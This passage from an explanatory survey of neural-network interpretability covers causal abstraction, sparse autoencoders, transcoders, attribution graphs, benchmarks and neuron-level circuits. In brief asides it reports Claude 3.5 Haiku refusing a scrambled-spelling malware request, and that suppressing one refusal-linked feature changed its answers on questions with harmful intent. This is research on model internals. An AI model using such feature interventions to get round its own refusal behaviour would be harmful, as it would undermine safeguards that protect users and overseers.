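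The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. They compared three kinds: single neurons, rotations as in DAS, and reversible neural networks, which can bend the coordinates as well as rotate them. On hierarchical equality, the accuracy of rotations dropped sharply in the third layer of a trained network, which would normally suggest that the intermediate variables are no longer there. The reversible networks had close to perfect accuracy in every layer. They also exceeded 80% accuracy when applied to an untrained network with random weights.

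Sutter and colleagues also tested language models on completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order the second time as the first. They tested it on Pythia, a family of small language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two larger sizes learn the task. Yet the bending maps reached 100% accuracy on models of every size before training, when the weights were random and the models could not do the task. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network gives the right answers.

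Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers allow only rotations, they may miss variables that a network stores in a more complicated way, but if they allow any map, a perfect score gives them no information about the network. An engineer with a powerful enough map could "find" a head variable in a pedestrian detector that has none.

### Several explanations for one network

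A simpler map doesn't guarantee a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested only two algorithms, matching the variables of each with sets of neurons. Each algorithm had perfect interchange intervention accuracy in several different places in the network.

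They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with circuits, which are subsets of the network's neurons and connections. Many circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each was consistent with several different sequences of logic gates. XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few ways to test an explanation. Harder tasks allow more tests, but larger networks also have many more candidate explanations.

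The two-neuron detector is ambiguous too. Besides y = 2 × head + legs, we could describe it with a variable for the number of body parts in view:

y = count + head

Both models are correct, and each has a linear change of coordinates under which its interventions match the network's. Switching off the head lowers the score by 2 points in the first model, where the legs are held fixed, but by only 1 in the second, where the count is held fixed. If we paint out the head in the picture, the count falls as well, so the total drop is 2 points in both models. The head's contribution inside the network therefore depends on which other variables the model contains.

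Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this matters. People who only want to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so, but those who want to understand how it works may feel that two incompatible explanations are worse than one, and would need stricter criteria to choose between them.

### Restricting the map

The most common response is to allow only linear maps, of which rotations are one kind. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that if a weighted sum can recover a variable, later parts of the network can probably read it easily too. They know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, but some smaller networks do store variables this way. Some recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols use a vector's direction for the symbol and its length for the symbol's position. No rotation can separate the two.

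Sutter and colleagues found some support for linear maps. The 410-million-weight Pythia model began to learn the names task at around training step 3,000. A complex nonlinear map scored almost perfectly throughout training, but the accuracy of rotations, which are linear, rose roughly as the model learned. A good test should behave as the rotations did, because a variable should be hard to find in a network that isn't using it. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formalize this intuition. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the rotations themselves may have learned part of the task.

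The kind of linear map allowed also affects how much a restriction to linear maps rules out. In the second detector, where the score doesn't depend on r₁, removing the head but not the legs means lowering r₁ by 1 and r₂ by 2. A linear map that reads the head from r₁ and writes to both neurons can do this. DAS has to read and write along the same direction, and no single direction works, so it finds no head variable. It also rules out the model with the count in the original detector. Those results seem sensible, but features in superposition have overlapping directions, so the same restriction could make DAS rule out a correct model of a network that relies on superposition.

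A second response is to test the map on inputs that weren't used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. The map had apparently memorised facts about particular names instead of finding a general variable for their order. In the pedestrian example, an engineer could likewise fit a head direction on one collection of photographs and test it on photographs of people in hats or under umbrellas. This check isn't a complete safeguard, because in the main experiments the maps generalised to unseen sentences built from familiar names.

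Geiger, Harding and Icard instead accept the theorem. They compare it to the argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition of carrying out a computation, almost any physical system carries out any computation. In Geiger and colleagues' view, a network does implement an algorithm if any map at all makes the interventions match, because that map gives real control over the network. But they distinguish implementing an algorithm from being well explained by it. Such maps are also hard to find in practice. For an algorithm that just copies the first object in the equality task, even the bending maps of Sutter and colleagues stayed at around 50%, probably because the maps were too small.

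On this account, a good explanation has to predict what the system will do in untested situations. Suppose a child solves hierarchical equality with pictures of shapes and faces. If the child is comparing the items within each pair and then comparing the two results, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite experiments in which linear maps helped to predict whether a language model would cope with new versions of a task, such as comparing prices in an unfamiliar currency. They expect the right restriction on maps to depend on the task and the kind of system.

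They also discuss a circuit much like the second detector, in which one variable records whether the first pair matches but the output depends only on another variable. The circuit implements the obvious algorithm by their definition, but they doubt that the algorithm explains it well. New inputs can reveal this problem in the detector. Suppose a cyclist's helmet stops r₁ from responding to the head but doesn't affect r₂. The engineer's formulas, head = r₁ and legs = r₂ − 2r₁, now describe a person with no head and three pairs of legs, while the network gives the same score as before.

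## Are learned features better units than neurons?

Distributed alignment search can find a direction for heads only after somebody proposes that the network has a head variable. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a long list of directions from the activations alone, and researchers then try to work out what each one stands for.

### Sparse autoencoders

The case for SAEs starts from superposition, under which a layer has too few neurons to give every feature its own. An SAE therefore rewrites a layer's activations h as a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero for any one input. In the notation of Shi and colleagues,

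z = σ(Uh + b)
ĥ = Dz + c

The first line is the encoder. It measures the activations along many directions, the rows of U, and the function σ sets weak readings to zero. The nonzero numbers in z are the activations of the learned features. The second line is the decoder, which gives each feature a direction, a column of D, and adds up the directions of the active features to rebuild the activations. The constants b and c are also learned. Training makes the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² small while keeping few features active, either by penalising the total of z or by keeping only the largest readings. The researcher chooses the number of features, known as the dictionary size. One SAE for GPT-4 has 16 million features.

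In the earlier example of two neurons that store dog, car and boat, an SAE with the right three directions exactly rebuilds the activations when a picture shows only one of the three. When a picture shows a dog and a car, the encoder activates each feature at half strength, so the decoder's output is half as large as the original activations. The other half is the error, h − ĥ, which no feature accounts for.

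If the learned directions match those a network uses, an SAE supplies the translation that was missing in 2018. The encoder turns neurons into concepts, and the decoder turns an intervention on a concept into settings for the neurons. Harradon and colleagues used autoencoders in much the same way.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes a layer's activations but not what the next block of neurons does with them. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output through a long list of sparse features, so it can replace the block. This makes the connections between features simple to calculate. If feature j in a later layer is active, the direct contribution of feature i to it is

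zᵢ × (Dᵢ · Uⱼ)

The dot means multiplying the direction that i writes by the direction that j reads, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the results. Only zᵢ changes with the input. With SAEs, the path between the two features runs through the MLP's nonlinear step, so the strength of the connection also changes with the input.

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained transcoders whose features each read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The largest had 10 million features for a small 18-layer language model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced all the small model's MLPs with a transcoder, its most likely next word stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because they left out prompts on which the original model was very confident.

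To study a single prompt, they add the transcoder's errors back as separate terms and hold the attention patterns fixed, so that the output matches the original model's exactly. They draw the result as an attribution graph, whose nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. Each arrow shows how much one node contributes directly to another.

In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feeding features that promote words starting with the right letter, which in turn feed a feature for saying "DAG". Neuronpedia, an interpretability research website, hosts replications and extensions of the method by contributors from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

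### Grouping features by hand

An attribution graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Removing the least influential nodes typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and about 80% of the explained behaviour, but the pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues therefore group features by hand into named units called supernodes. In the acronym prompt, they combine three features that respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, because only the initial D matters here.

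They then test the groups in the original model by reversing the sign of every feature in a group. Suppressing the "Digital" group weakened the group that promotes the output "DA", as expected from the graph. This supports the group's causal role but doesn't test each feature separately.

The need to group learned features shows that they, like neurons, can be too fine-grained for a reader. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but each feature they found covered only some of the prompts. Larger transcoders had less general features.

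There is also no single right way to group features. The three "digital" features belong together when the task uses the word's first letter, but a question about digital cameras might require different groups. Ameisen and colleagues tried several automatic ways of clustering features, and none produced all the groups they needed. Some of their groups also contain polysemantic features. For example, the Michael Jordan group includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan.

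A language model can do some of this work. In *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, a model sorts features into groups based on their descriptions. Automatic tests rate these groups as interpretable as those made by humans. The model found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts with two-step questions about capitals. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* instead groups features by fixed rules, based on how they respond to a few prompts about chosen concepts. Both methods save labour, but people still read groups of features rather than single features.

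### Locating a known variable

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) of Mueller and colleagues allows a direct comparison between learned features and neurons. One part scores methods for finding circuits. The other specifies a variable in advance and scores how well methods using different units locate it inside a language model. The tasks include addition, completing a sentence with the right name, answering multiple-choice questions and recalling facts about cities.

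One variable is the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Suppose a question asks for the colour of a brown box, and "brown" is the fourth option, D. The hypothesis is that the model first works out that the answer is fourth and then looks up the letter. In a second question, the options are lettered P, Q, R and S, and the right answer is second. The model should answer B to the first question if the experimenter has copied only the position into it from the second, but Q if the experimenter has copied the letter instead.

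The table gives interchange intervention accuracy in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The first three columns are for the position of the answer, and the last is for a city's continent.

| Units copied | Colour questions, Gemma-2 | Colour questions, Llama-3.1 | Science questions, Gemma-2 | Continents, Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised directions | 77 (93) | 77 (91) | 76 (88) | 75 (85) |
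| Selected neurons | 63 (84) | 66 (73) | 63 (80) | 66 (71) |
| Selected SAE features | 51 (65) | 58 (65) | 54 (70) | 64 (72) |
| Whole vector | 44 (77) | 46 (68) | 43 (74) | 48 (62) |

The supervised directions, found by distributed alignment search, did best throughout. The neurons usually beat the SAE features, but this does not show that single neurons are readable, because Mueller and colleagues trained a mask to pick whichever combination of neurons made the model behave as the hypothesis predicts. A "neuron" here is any coordinate of the vector that passes between layers, not a unit in an MLP, and a person looking at one would probably learn nothing about the position of an answer.

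They selected the SAE features in the same way, so the hypothesis gave neither kind of unit an advantage, but the amount of data may have. The colour task has only about 100 training examples, which is not many for choosing from a very long list of features. The gap persisted on the science questions, which had over 2,000 examples, but nearly vanished on the continents, part of a city task with 100,000 examples in total. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

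In their best layer, copying the SAE features also did worse on answer position than copying the whole vector. Copying only the features omits whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, which may be part of the reason.

A workshop on interpreting language models later used the benchmark for an open competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that only one team entered the part on locating variables. The team's two methods added nonlinear steps to the training of distributed alignment search. On Llama-3.1, the average score rose from 75 to 84 for continents and from 77 to 81 for answer position in the colour questions. The one method entered for addition scored 53, against 54 for the original search. The team submitted no results for Gemma-2 and no new SAE.

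Arad and colleagues call for further checks on these gains because of the problem Sutter and colleagues found with flexible maps. Even without the gains, supervised directions remain the best units in the benchmark when the researcher already knows which variable to look for.

### Splitting and absorption

The training objective can itself produce features at the wrong level of detail. Suppose a layer has one direction for heads and another, at right angles to it, for helmets, and helmets only ever appear on heads. The activations are then "head" for a bare head and "head + helmet" for a cyclist. Two different SAEs can rebuild them perfectly:

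| | First feature | Second feature | Features active for a cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate concepts | active for any head, writes "head" | active for a helmet, writes "helmet" | 2 |
| Absorption | active for a bare head, writes "head" | active for a helmet, writes "head + helmet" | 1 |

A penalty on active features favours the second SAE, although the first matches the concepts. In the second SAE, the specific feature activates in place of the general one on some inputs, which is called absorption. An engineer looking only at the pictures that most activate the general feature would name it "head". If the engineer then zeroed it in a photograph of a cyclist, they would see no change and might conclude that the cyclist's head didn't matter.

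In a study that Shi and colleagues review, one feature in Gemma-2 2B responded to words beginning with S but not to "short". When the model was asked for the first letter of "short", zeroing a feature specific to that word greatly reduced the model's preference for the right letter, while zeroing any other feature had little effect. The average rate of this kind of absorption on the spelling task reached about 35% across many SAEs.

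Splitting is a related problem, in which several narrow features replace one general feature. An SAE can split a concept even when the data contain no finer structure. In another experiment, the activations formed two clusters in a 100-dimensional space. An SAE with 1,000 features achieved a better combination of error and sparsity than the best possible SAE with two features.

Researchers have tried to correct absorption by changing the training. A Matryoshka SAE is trained to rebuild the activations using only the first part of its list of features, then a longer part, and so on. The early features have to work without the specialised ones later in the list, so they tend to stay general. This lowered absorption in the spelling task from 0.49 to 0.05, but the SAE explained two percentage points less of the variation in the activations. However, the researcher imposes the hierarchy, and the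 network may not use it.

### Dictionary size and random seeds

The features an SAE learns depend on the size of its dictionary. If the dictionary is too small, the SAE merges concepts that often occur together. In a comparison of more than 200 SAEs, enlarging the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 features improved both the reconstruction and the written descriptions of the features, but it made absorption worse in every design except Matryoshka.

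A larger dictionary of features doesn't necessarily bring researchers closer to indivisible concepts. One team trained a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions that a first SAE had learned from GPT-2. The second SAE explained 55% of the variation in those directions, using about four of its own features for each. Many of the original features could therefore be combinations of simpler ones, though the experiment did not test whether GPT-2 uses those simpler features.

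Features also depend on the seed, the random numbers that start the training, though the evidence on this is mixed. When two SAEs with 3,072 features each were trained with different seeds, 94% of the features in the first had a close match in the second. But some SAEs trained only to preserve the network's output learned different features with each seed. In another study, the features that recurred across runs carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the output. The features that didn't recur had weak effects, and together they often covered the same small set of directions but divided it differently in each run.

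Experiments with partly random SAEs give more reason for caution. Researchers kept one set of an SAE's directions at or near its random starting values and trained the rest. These SAEs scored 0.87 on an automatic test of written descriptions, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. On a test of causal editing, they scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. A good score on either test is therefore weak evidence that training found the network's own directions. A stricter test measured whether changing a few features could control GPT-2's behavior on a particular task. An SAE with random decoder directions did markedly worse on this test, so training does make some difference.

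### Errors and fixed attention

The error terms in an attribution graph make its output exact, but they are no easier to interpret than neurons. In the graphs for the 18-layer model, about 39% of the influence from the prompt to the output passed through at least one error term. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the figure was 63%.

Sometimes the errors hide everything of interest. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused when Ameisen and colleagues asked it for malware in scrambled spelling. Nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. In a companion study of the same model, the researchers judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

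Holding the attention patterns fixed causes another gap. When the model correctly chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to a feature for words following "(b)". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year, because attention carried out that step.

A graph is also a causal model of the substitute network, which may work differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to features in both networks and compared the effects. The effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew over further layers. The graph's predictions about interventions therefore need testing in the original model, a requirement that causal abstraction formalizes.

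### The case for learned features

Researchers who favour learned features can reply that MIB tests them on a task they weren't made for. Its hypotheses come from people, so a method gets no credit for suggesting a variable that nobody had considered. Attribution graphs suggested such variables for addition. In the graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one path works out the last digit, through features for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and another estimates the size of the total. The two combine to give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which still has the right tens digit.

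None of the groups in that account represents a carry, the variable that Mueller and colleagues looked for in other models, so a researcher who tested only for a carry would have missed both paths. But discovery still depends on labeling features correctly. When Ameisen and colleagues judged features only by the texts that activated them, they sometimes mistook a "6 plus 9" feature for one that represents any sum ending in 5.

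Learned features also do better than neurons in some direct comparisons. Ameisen and colleagues' features gave a better trade-off between readable units, few active units and accurate reconstruction than the same model's neurons did. In a small language model, about 100 SAE features and error terms accounted for most of the behaviour on grammatical agreement, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. However, researchers have since found neuron circuits that match SAE circuits.

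A single learned feature can have a large effect, too. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but only 48% of them after researchers added harmful intent to the questions. Suppressing one feature linked to refusal raised accuracy to 93%. This comes much closer to intervening on a nameable concept than anything Huang and colleagues achieved with single neurons in GPT-2 XL, although the models and tests differed.

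Supervised methods still work better for concepts chosen in advance. In a test of 500 concepts, directions fitted to labelled examples detected the concepts better than SAE features did. An engineer who wants a head variable and has photographs labelled for heads should probably start with a supervised direction. SAEs are more useful when the engineer doesn't know what the detector responds to, but Shi and colleagues note that the comparisons they review don't measure this benefit.

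### Alternatives from 2026

One newer method, adversarial parameter decomposition, divides a network's trained weights into units instead of its activations. It looks for simple components that add up to the original weights, with only a few components mattering on any one input. In a language model with 67 million weights, about 6,500 to 7,000 components were in use whether researchers allowed half or four times as many as in their main experiment. This suggests that the method avoids some of the splitting seen in transcoders, where the number of features in use grew with the dictionary size. But removing certain combinations of supposedly unimportant components still changed the output drastically.

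Another method, the Jacobian lens, produces directions that are each named by a word. For each word in a language model's vocabulary, researchers calculate how a small change in a layer's activations would affect the chance of the model producing that word, now or later in the text. Averaging over many texts gives one direction per word in each layer. For a typical concept, the best 16 directions covered only 6 to 7% of the variation in its activations. Yet when researchers swapped that part of the activations for the corresponding part of a second concept, the second concept appeared among the top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. The names are limited to words the model can produce, and nobody appears to have replicated the results.

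In image classifiers, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, apply an SAE to what neurons contribute to the output instead of to their activations. The simplest measure of a neuron's contribution is

contribution = activation × rate at which the output changes with that activation

In the detector where r₁ = H and the score depends only on r₂, neuron r₁ is active whenever there is a head, but its contribution to the score is always zero. An SAE trained on activations could learn a head feature that has no effect on the score, whereas one trained on contributions would leave that feature out.

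In the original detector, where y = 1.5r₁ + 0.5r₂, a picture of a head alone gives contributions of 1.5 and 0.5. Treated as one unit, this pattern adds 2 points to y, which is the head's full effect. The pattern for legs is 1.5 and −0.5. Melander and colleagues would lose the −0.5, because they keep only positive contributions when looking for patterns.

They applied a refined version of the measure, in which contributions add up to the output score, to ResNet-50 using 50,000 photographs. The SAE then learned patterns of channels that tend to contribute together, which they call modes. Ablating 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes most closely related to black widow spiders, greatly reduced the network's ability to recognise these spiders and had little effect on other classes. Modes based on contributions generally identified the channels needed for a class more efficiently than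 modes based on activations.

The results changed little with the random seed, but Melander and colleagues checked this after summing each class's modes, so individual modes might still vary. Most of their tests also concern whole classes, not parts of objects such as heads. Some modes do seem to pick out parts. Maps of two violin-related modes highlighted features such as shiny wood and hands in pictures from several classes. Ablation worked less well on a vision transformer, and they have so far examined only how the method scales on language models.

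## Can circuits of neurons be made readable?

One argument for learned features is that they gave much smaller circuits than neurons did in a study of grammatical agreement. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons between neurons and SAE features measured the neurons in the wrong place.

### Activations inside the MLP

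An MLP block multiplies its neurons' activations by another weight matrix to produce its output. Earlier studies of circuits used the coordinates of that output, rather than the activations, as their "neurons".

A neuron's effect is hard to isolate in those coordinates because the matrix spreads it over many of them. In the pedestrian detector, for example, a block has one neuron H for heads and one neuron L for legs, and its outputs are r₁ = H + L and r₂ = H − L. A circuit for heads needs one neuron if we measure inside the block, but both coordinates if we measure the output. The outputs of a large language model have thousands of coordinates, so the difference can be much greater.

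Arora and colleagues suggest that training also pushes features to line up with single neurons, because the MLP's nonlinear step acts on each neuron separately. No such step acts on the output coordinates. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits the earlier finding that the units of an image classifier matched far more concepts than random mixtures of the same units.

### Two hundred neurons for agreement

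They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", which has to continue with "does" and not "do". The measure m is the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. To test a circuit C, they set every unit outside it to its average and calculated

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every unit ablated. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that m is 5 for the whole model, 1 with everything ablated and 4.8 for the circuit alone. The faithfulness is then 3.8/4 = 0.95. They also ablated the circuit and kept everything else. The same formula should then give a value near 0, because a complete circuit leaves nothing behind that can do the task.

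To choose the neurons, they compared each sentence with a version whose subject was switched between singular and plural. They multiplied the change in each neuron's activation by the rate at which m changes with that activation. Integrated gradients, a standard method, averages this rate over several steps between the two sentences. With it, circuits of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, though still somewhat larger than SAE circuits.

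Another method, RelP, closed the remaining gap. It treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers for a given sentence, so it can calculate all the rates in a single pass. About 200 neurons chosen this way gave nearly perfect scores on sentences that had not been used to choose them. A neuron that matters at two positions in a sentence counts twice. Arora and colleagues used the simplified calculation only to choose neurons and ran the tests on the original model.

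These sentences follow four simple templates, so they are an easy case. Counting neurons also ignores the connections between them. When the researchers started with 1,000 neurons and pruned the connections, they needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness, which is far too many for a person to read, even if the circuit is small compared with the model.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

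Arora and colleagues then studied a task whose steps should be easier to name. They asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Answering "Austin" presumably takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Anthropic researchers had already used transcoder features to find those two steps in another model.

The tracing method found 257 neurons with a sizeable effect on the model's top five candidate words. Another team had already used a language model to write descriptions of Llama's neurons. Using these descriptions, Arora and colleagues picked 23 neurons with particularly meaningful ones and sorted them by hand into six groups: "capital" (6 neurons), "state" (6), "Dallas" (2), "Texas" (2), "say a capital" (4) and "say Austin" (3).

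The group names fit the question better than they fit some of the neurons. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the description of one "say Austin" neuron is about words ending in "un". A reader who saw only those descriptions would struggle to guess what the neurons contribute to this answer.

To test the groups, the researchers multiplied the activations in each by a chosen factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state, as we would expect if the group carries the intermediate step. However, choosing a separate factor for each group makes the test easier to pass, and the six groups leave out 234 of the 257 neurons.

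Arora and colleagues varied the activation of a single neuron, number 8,079 in layer 23, between zero and twice its normal value on 50 questions about state capitals. The neuron belongs to the "say a capital" group, and its description is "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". On most of the questions, they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

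Huang and colleagues had found no task on which changing one neuron in GPT-2 XL had the effect its description implied. Arora and colleagues' different result may partly reflect their choice of neuron, since they started with the most influential one in its group. The models' designs may also contribute. Llama uses a newer kind of MLP that multiplies one set of numbers by another, and Arora and colleagues speculate that this lets a model store more features while keeping few neurons active.

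They still consider a reasonably comprehensive circuit too large for a person to interpret easily. They call for principled ways to group neurons and better automatic descriptions, which would replace the two steps they did partly by hand.

### Grouping neurons automatically

The same researchers automated both steps in *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a system that describes each neuron by two lists of numbers. One records how much each word of the prompt contributes to the neuron's activation, and the other how much the neuron contributes to each candidate for the next word. People usually judge a neuron by the text around its strongest activations, but beyond the first three layers of Llama, the eight preceding words or word pieces explained too little of the activation.

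ADAG compares two neurons by calculating how similar their input lists are (a) and how similar their output lists are (b), with negative similarities counted as zero. It then combines the two numbers into a harmonic mean:

similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

Suppose two neurons respond to the same words, so that a = 0.9, but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, so that b = 0. The arithmetic mean of a and b is 0.45, which might put the neurons in the same group. The harmonic mean is 0, which keeps them apart. If they were grouped together, their effects would partly cancel out when someone intervened on the group.

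A clustering algorithm then forms the groups, although a person still chooses how many. Language models write several descriptions of each group, and other language models try to predict the group's numbers from them. On eight groups that people had assembled for the Dallas question, predictions from the automatic descriptions had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true input numbers, compared with 0.78 for an expert's descriptions. For the output numbers, the correlations were 0.81 for the automatic descriptions and 0.65 for the expert's. The automatic system could submit the best of 20 attempts. The scores also measure how useful a description is to a language model, which may differ from how useful it is to a person.

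With 64 groups, ADAG recovered much of the Dallas circuit. The model normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%.

| Group set to zero | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| "capital city first token" | "Texas" becomes the top answer, at 93.4% |
| "Dallas Texas" | "Austin" falls to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rises to 22.1% |
| "not southern capitals" | "Austin" rises to 98.4% |

Zeroing most of the other groups had little effect. Arora and colleagues conclude that even a complete account in terms of clean units would have to be translated into human language.

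That step may not work for some neurons. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* applies the same grouping procedure to neurons and to transcoder features in Gemma-2-2B, on 100 questions about capitals. The procedure placed 60.2% of the features in named groups but only 21.6% of the neurons. For the question about the state containing Burlington, it found a "Vermont" group among the features but none among the neurons. The comparison puts neurons at a slight disadvantage because each graph included about 148 of them and only 45 features, so many of the neurons probably had less influence. The procedure grouped similar numbers of each, with 32 neurons and 27 features per graph.

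A group's name can also score well without explaining the computation. When the procedure grouped transcoder features on about 200 addition problems, only 12 of its 1,885 groups had names that referred to an arithmetic mechanism. Most referred to particular digits or symbols in the problem. Yet in a sample of these graphs, a language model given a group's description picked the right feature out of ten 87% of the time.

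### Training a network with few connections

Another option is to train networks whose neurons are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. They tightened this limit gradually, leaving only about 1 weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. Using a feature that is spread over many neurons takes many connections, so the limit makes the network less likely to spread its features out.

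The models were tested on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task, a pruning algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when everything outside it was fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted Python code equally well.

In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Gao and colleagues could draw the entire circuit, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Each edge is a single weight. A node can be a neuron, a channel in an attention head, or a point where one of these reads from or writes to the vector that passes between layers. A neuron with one input and one output therefore counts as three nodes and two edges.

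The circuit works in two steps. In the first layer, two neurons respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both kinds of mark and so detects that a string has begun. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from there to the end of the string. The model then predicts a double mark if the copied value is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

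A more demanding test is whether such an account predicts mistakes that nobody has yet seen. In another task, the model closes a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. Gao and colleagues found that it estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and checking whether the result is above a threshold. With invented numbers and a threshold of 0.15, this gives:

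| Text so far | Open brackets | Length | Average | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one bracket (right) |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two brackets (right) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | two brackets (wrong) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | one bracket (wrong) |

The real model made both of these mistakes. The researchers checked the error on long lists in the complete model as well as in the pruned circuit. The explanation meets Woodward's standard because it correctly predicts what would happen if the input were different.

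However, these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce a frontier model. Each of the three circuits they interpreted took a researcher about a day.

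Researchers have also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the two together, with maps that translate between their activations. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model. This made the ordinary model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. The researchers call these results preliminary.

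### Does the whole model use the pruned circuit?

A circuit can do a task on its own even if the full network does it differently. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jacob_drori trained small sparse models on simple stories and applied much the same pruning algorithm. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than an ordinary model, as Gao and colleagues had found, and the circuits looked interpretable. Four further tests gave reasons to doubt that these circuits reflect how the full models work.

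One test used a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when leo went to the woods," the circuit had to produce "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. The pruning algorithm found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, continuing with "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. This size difference is somewhat reassuring, but the complete model had no reason to contain a circuit for the nonsense task.

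Pruning may create such circuits by removing a unit that normally cancels out another. Suppose one unit adds 4 to the score for "is" and another subtracts 4, so the complete model gives the word no support. If the algorithm deletes the second unit, the pruned model will favour "is". One commenter on the post described this problem and suspected it also affects recent work on neurons, but had not checked. The 200-neuron circuits are probably less prone to it, because Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons by their estimated effects in the complete model rather than searching for the deletions that gave the best score.

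The post also compares individual nodes before and after pruning. One node was positive for male names in the original model but negative for female names in the pruned one. In another circuit, an attention head that normally focused on the name gave every word equal weight after pruning. A person who labeled these parts based on their behavior in the pruned model would describe the original wrongly.

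The last test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. The pruning examples always paired a male name with a female one, so two rules fitted them equally well:

| First name, second name | Gender of the first name | Opposite gender to the second name |
|---|---|---|
| Leo, Mia | him | him |
| Rita, Alex | her | her |
| Leo, Alex | him | her |
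| Rita, Mia | her | him |

Even when both names had the same gender, the complete model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it must mostly have followed the rule about the first name. Of the algorithm's 100 runs from different random starting points, 77 produced a circuit accurate enough to count. Many of those circuits followed only the other rule and gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched.

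The post's method sets masked units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. According to the post, using averages might have produced more faithful circuits, but the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would have needed about 100 nodes. This criticism applies to the pruning algorithm and leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea. Gao and colleagues had warned that their ablation test measured faithfulness imperfectly. Their bracket circuit has better support than most because it predicted errors in the complete model.

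### Consistency and specificity

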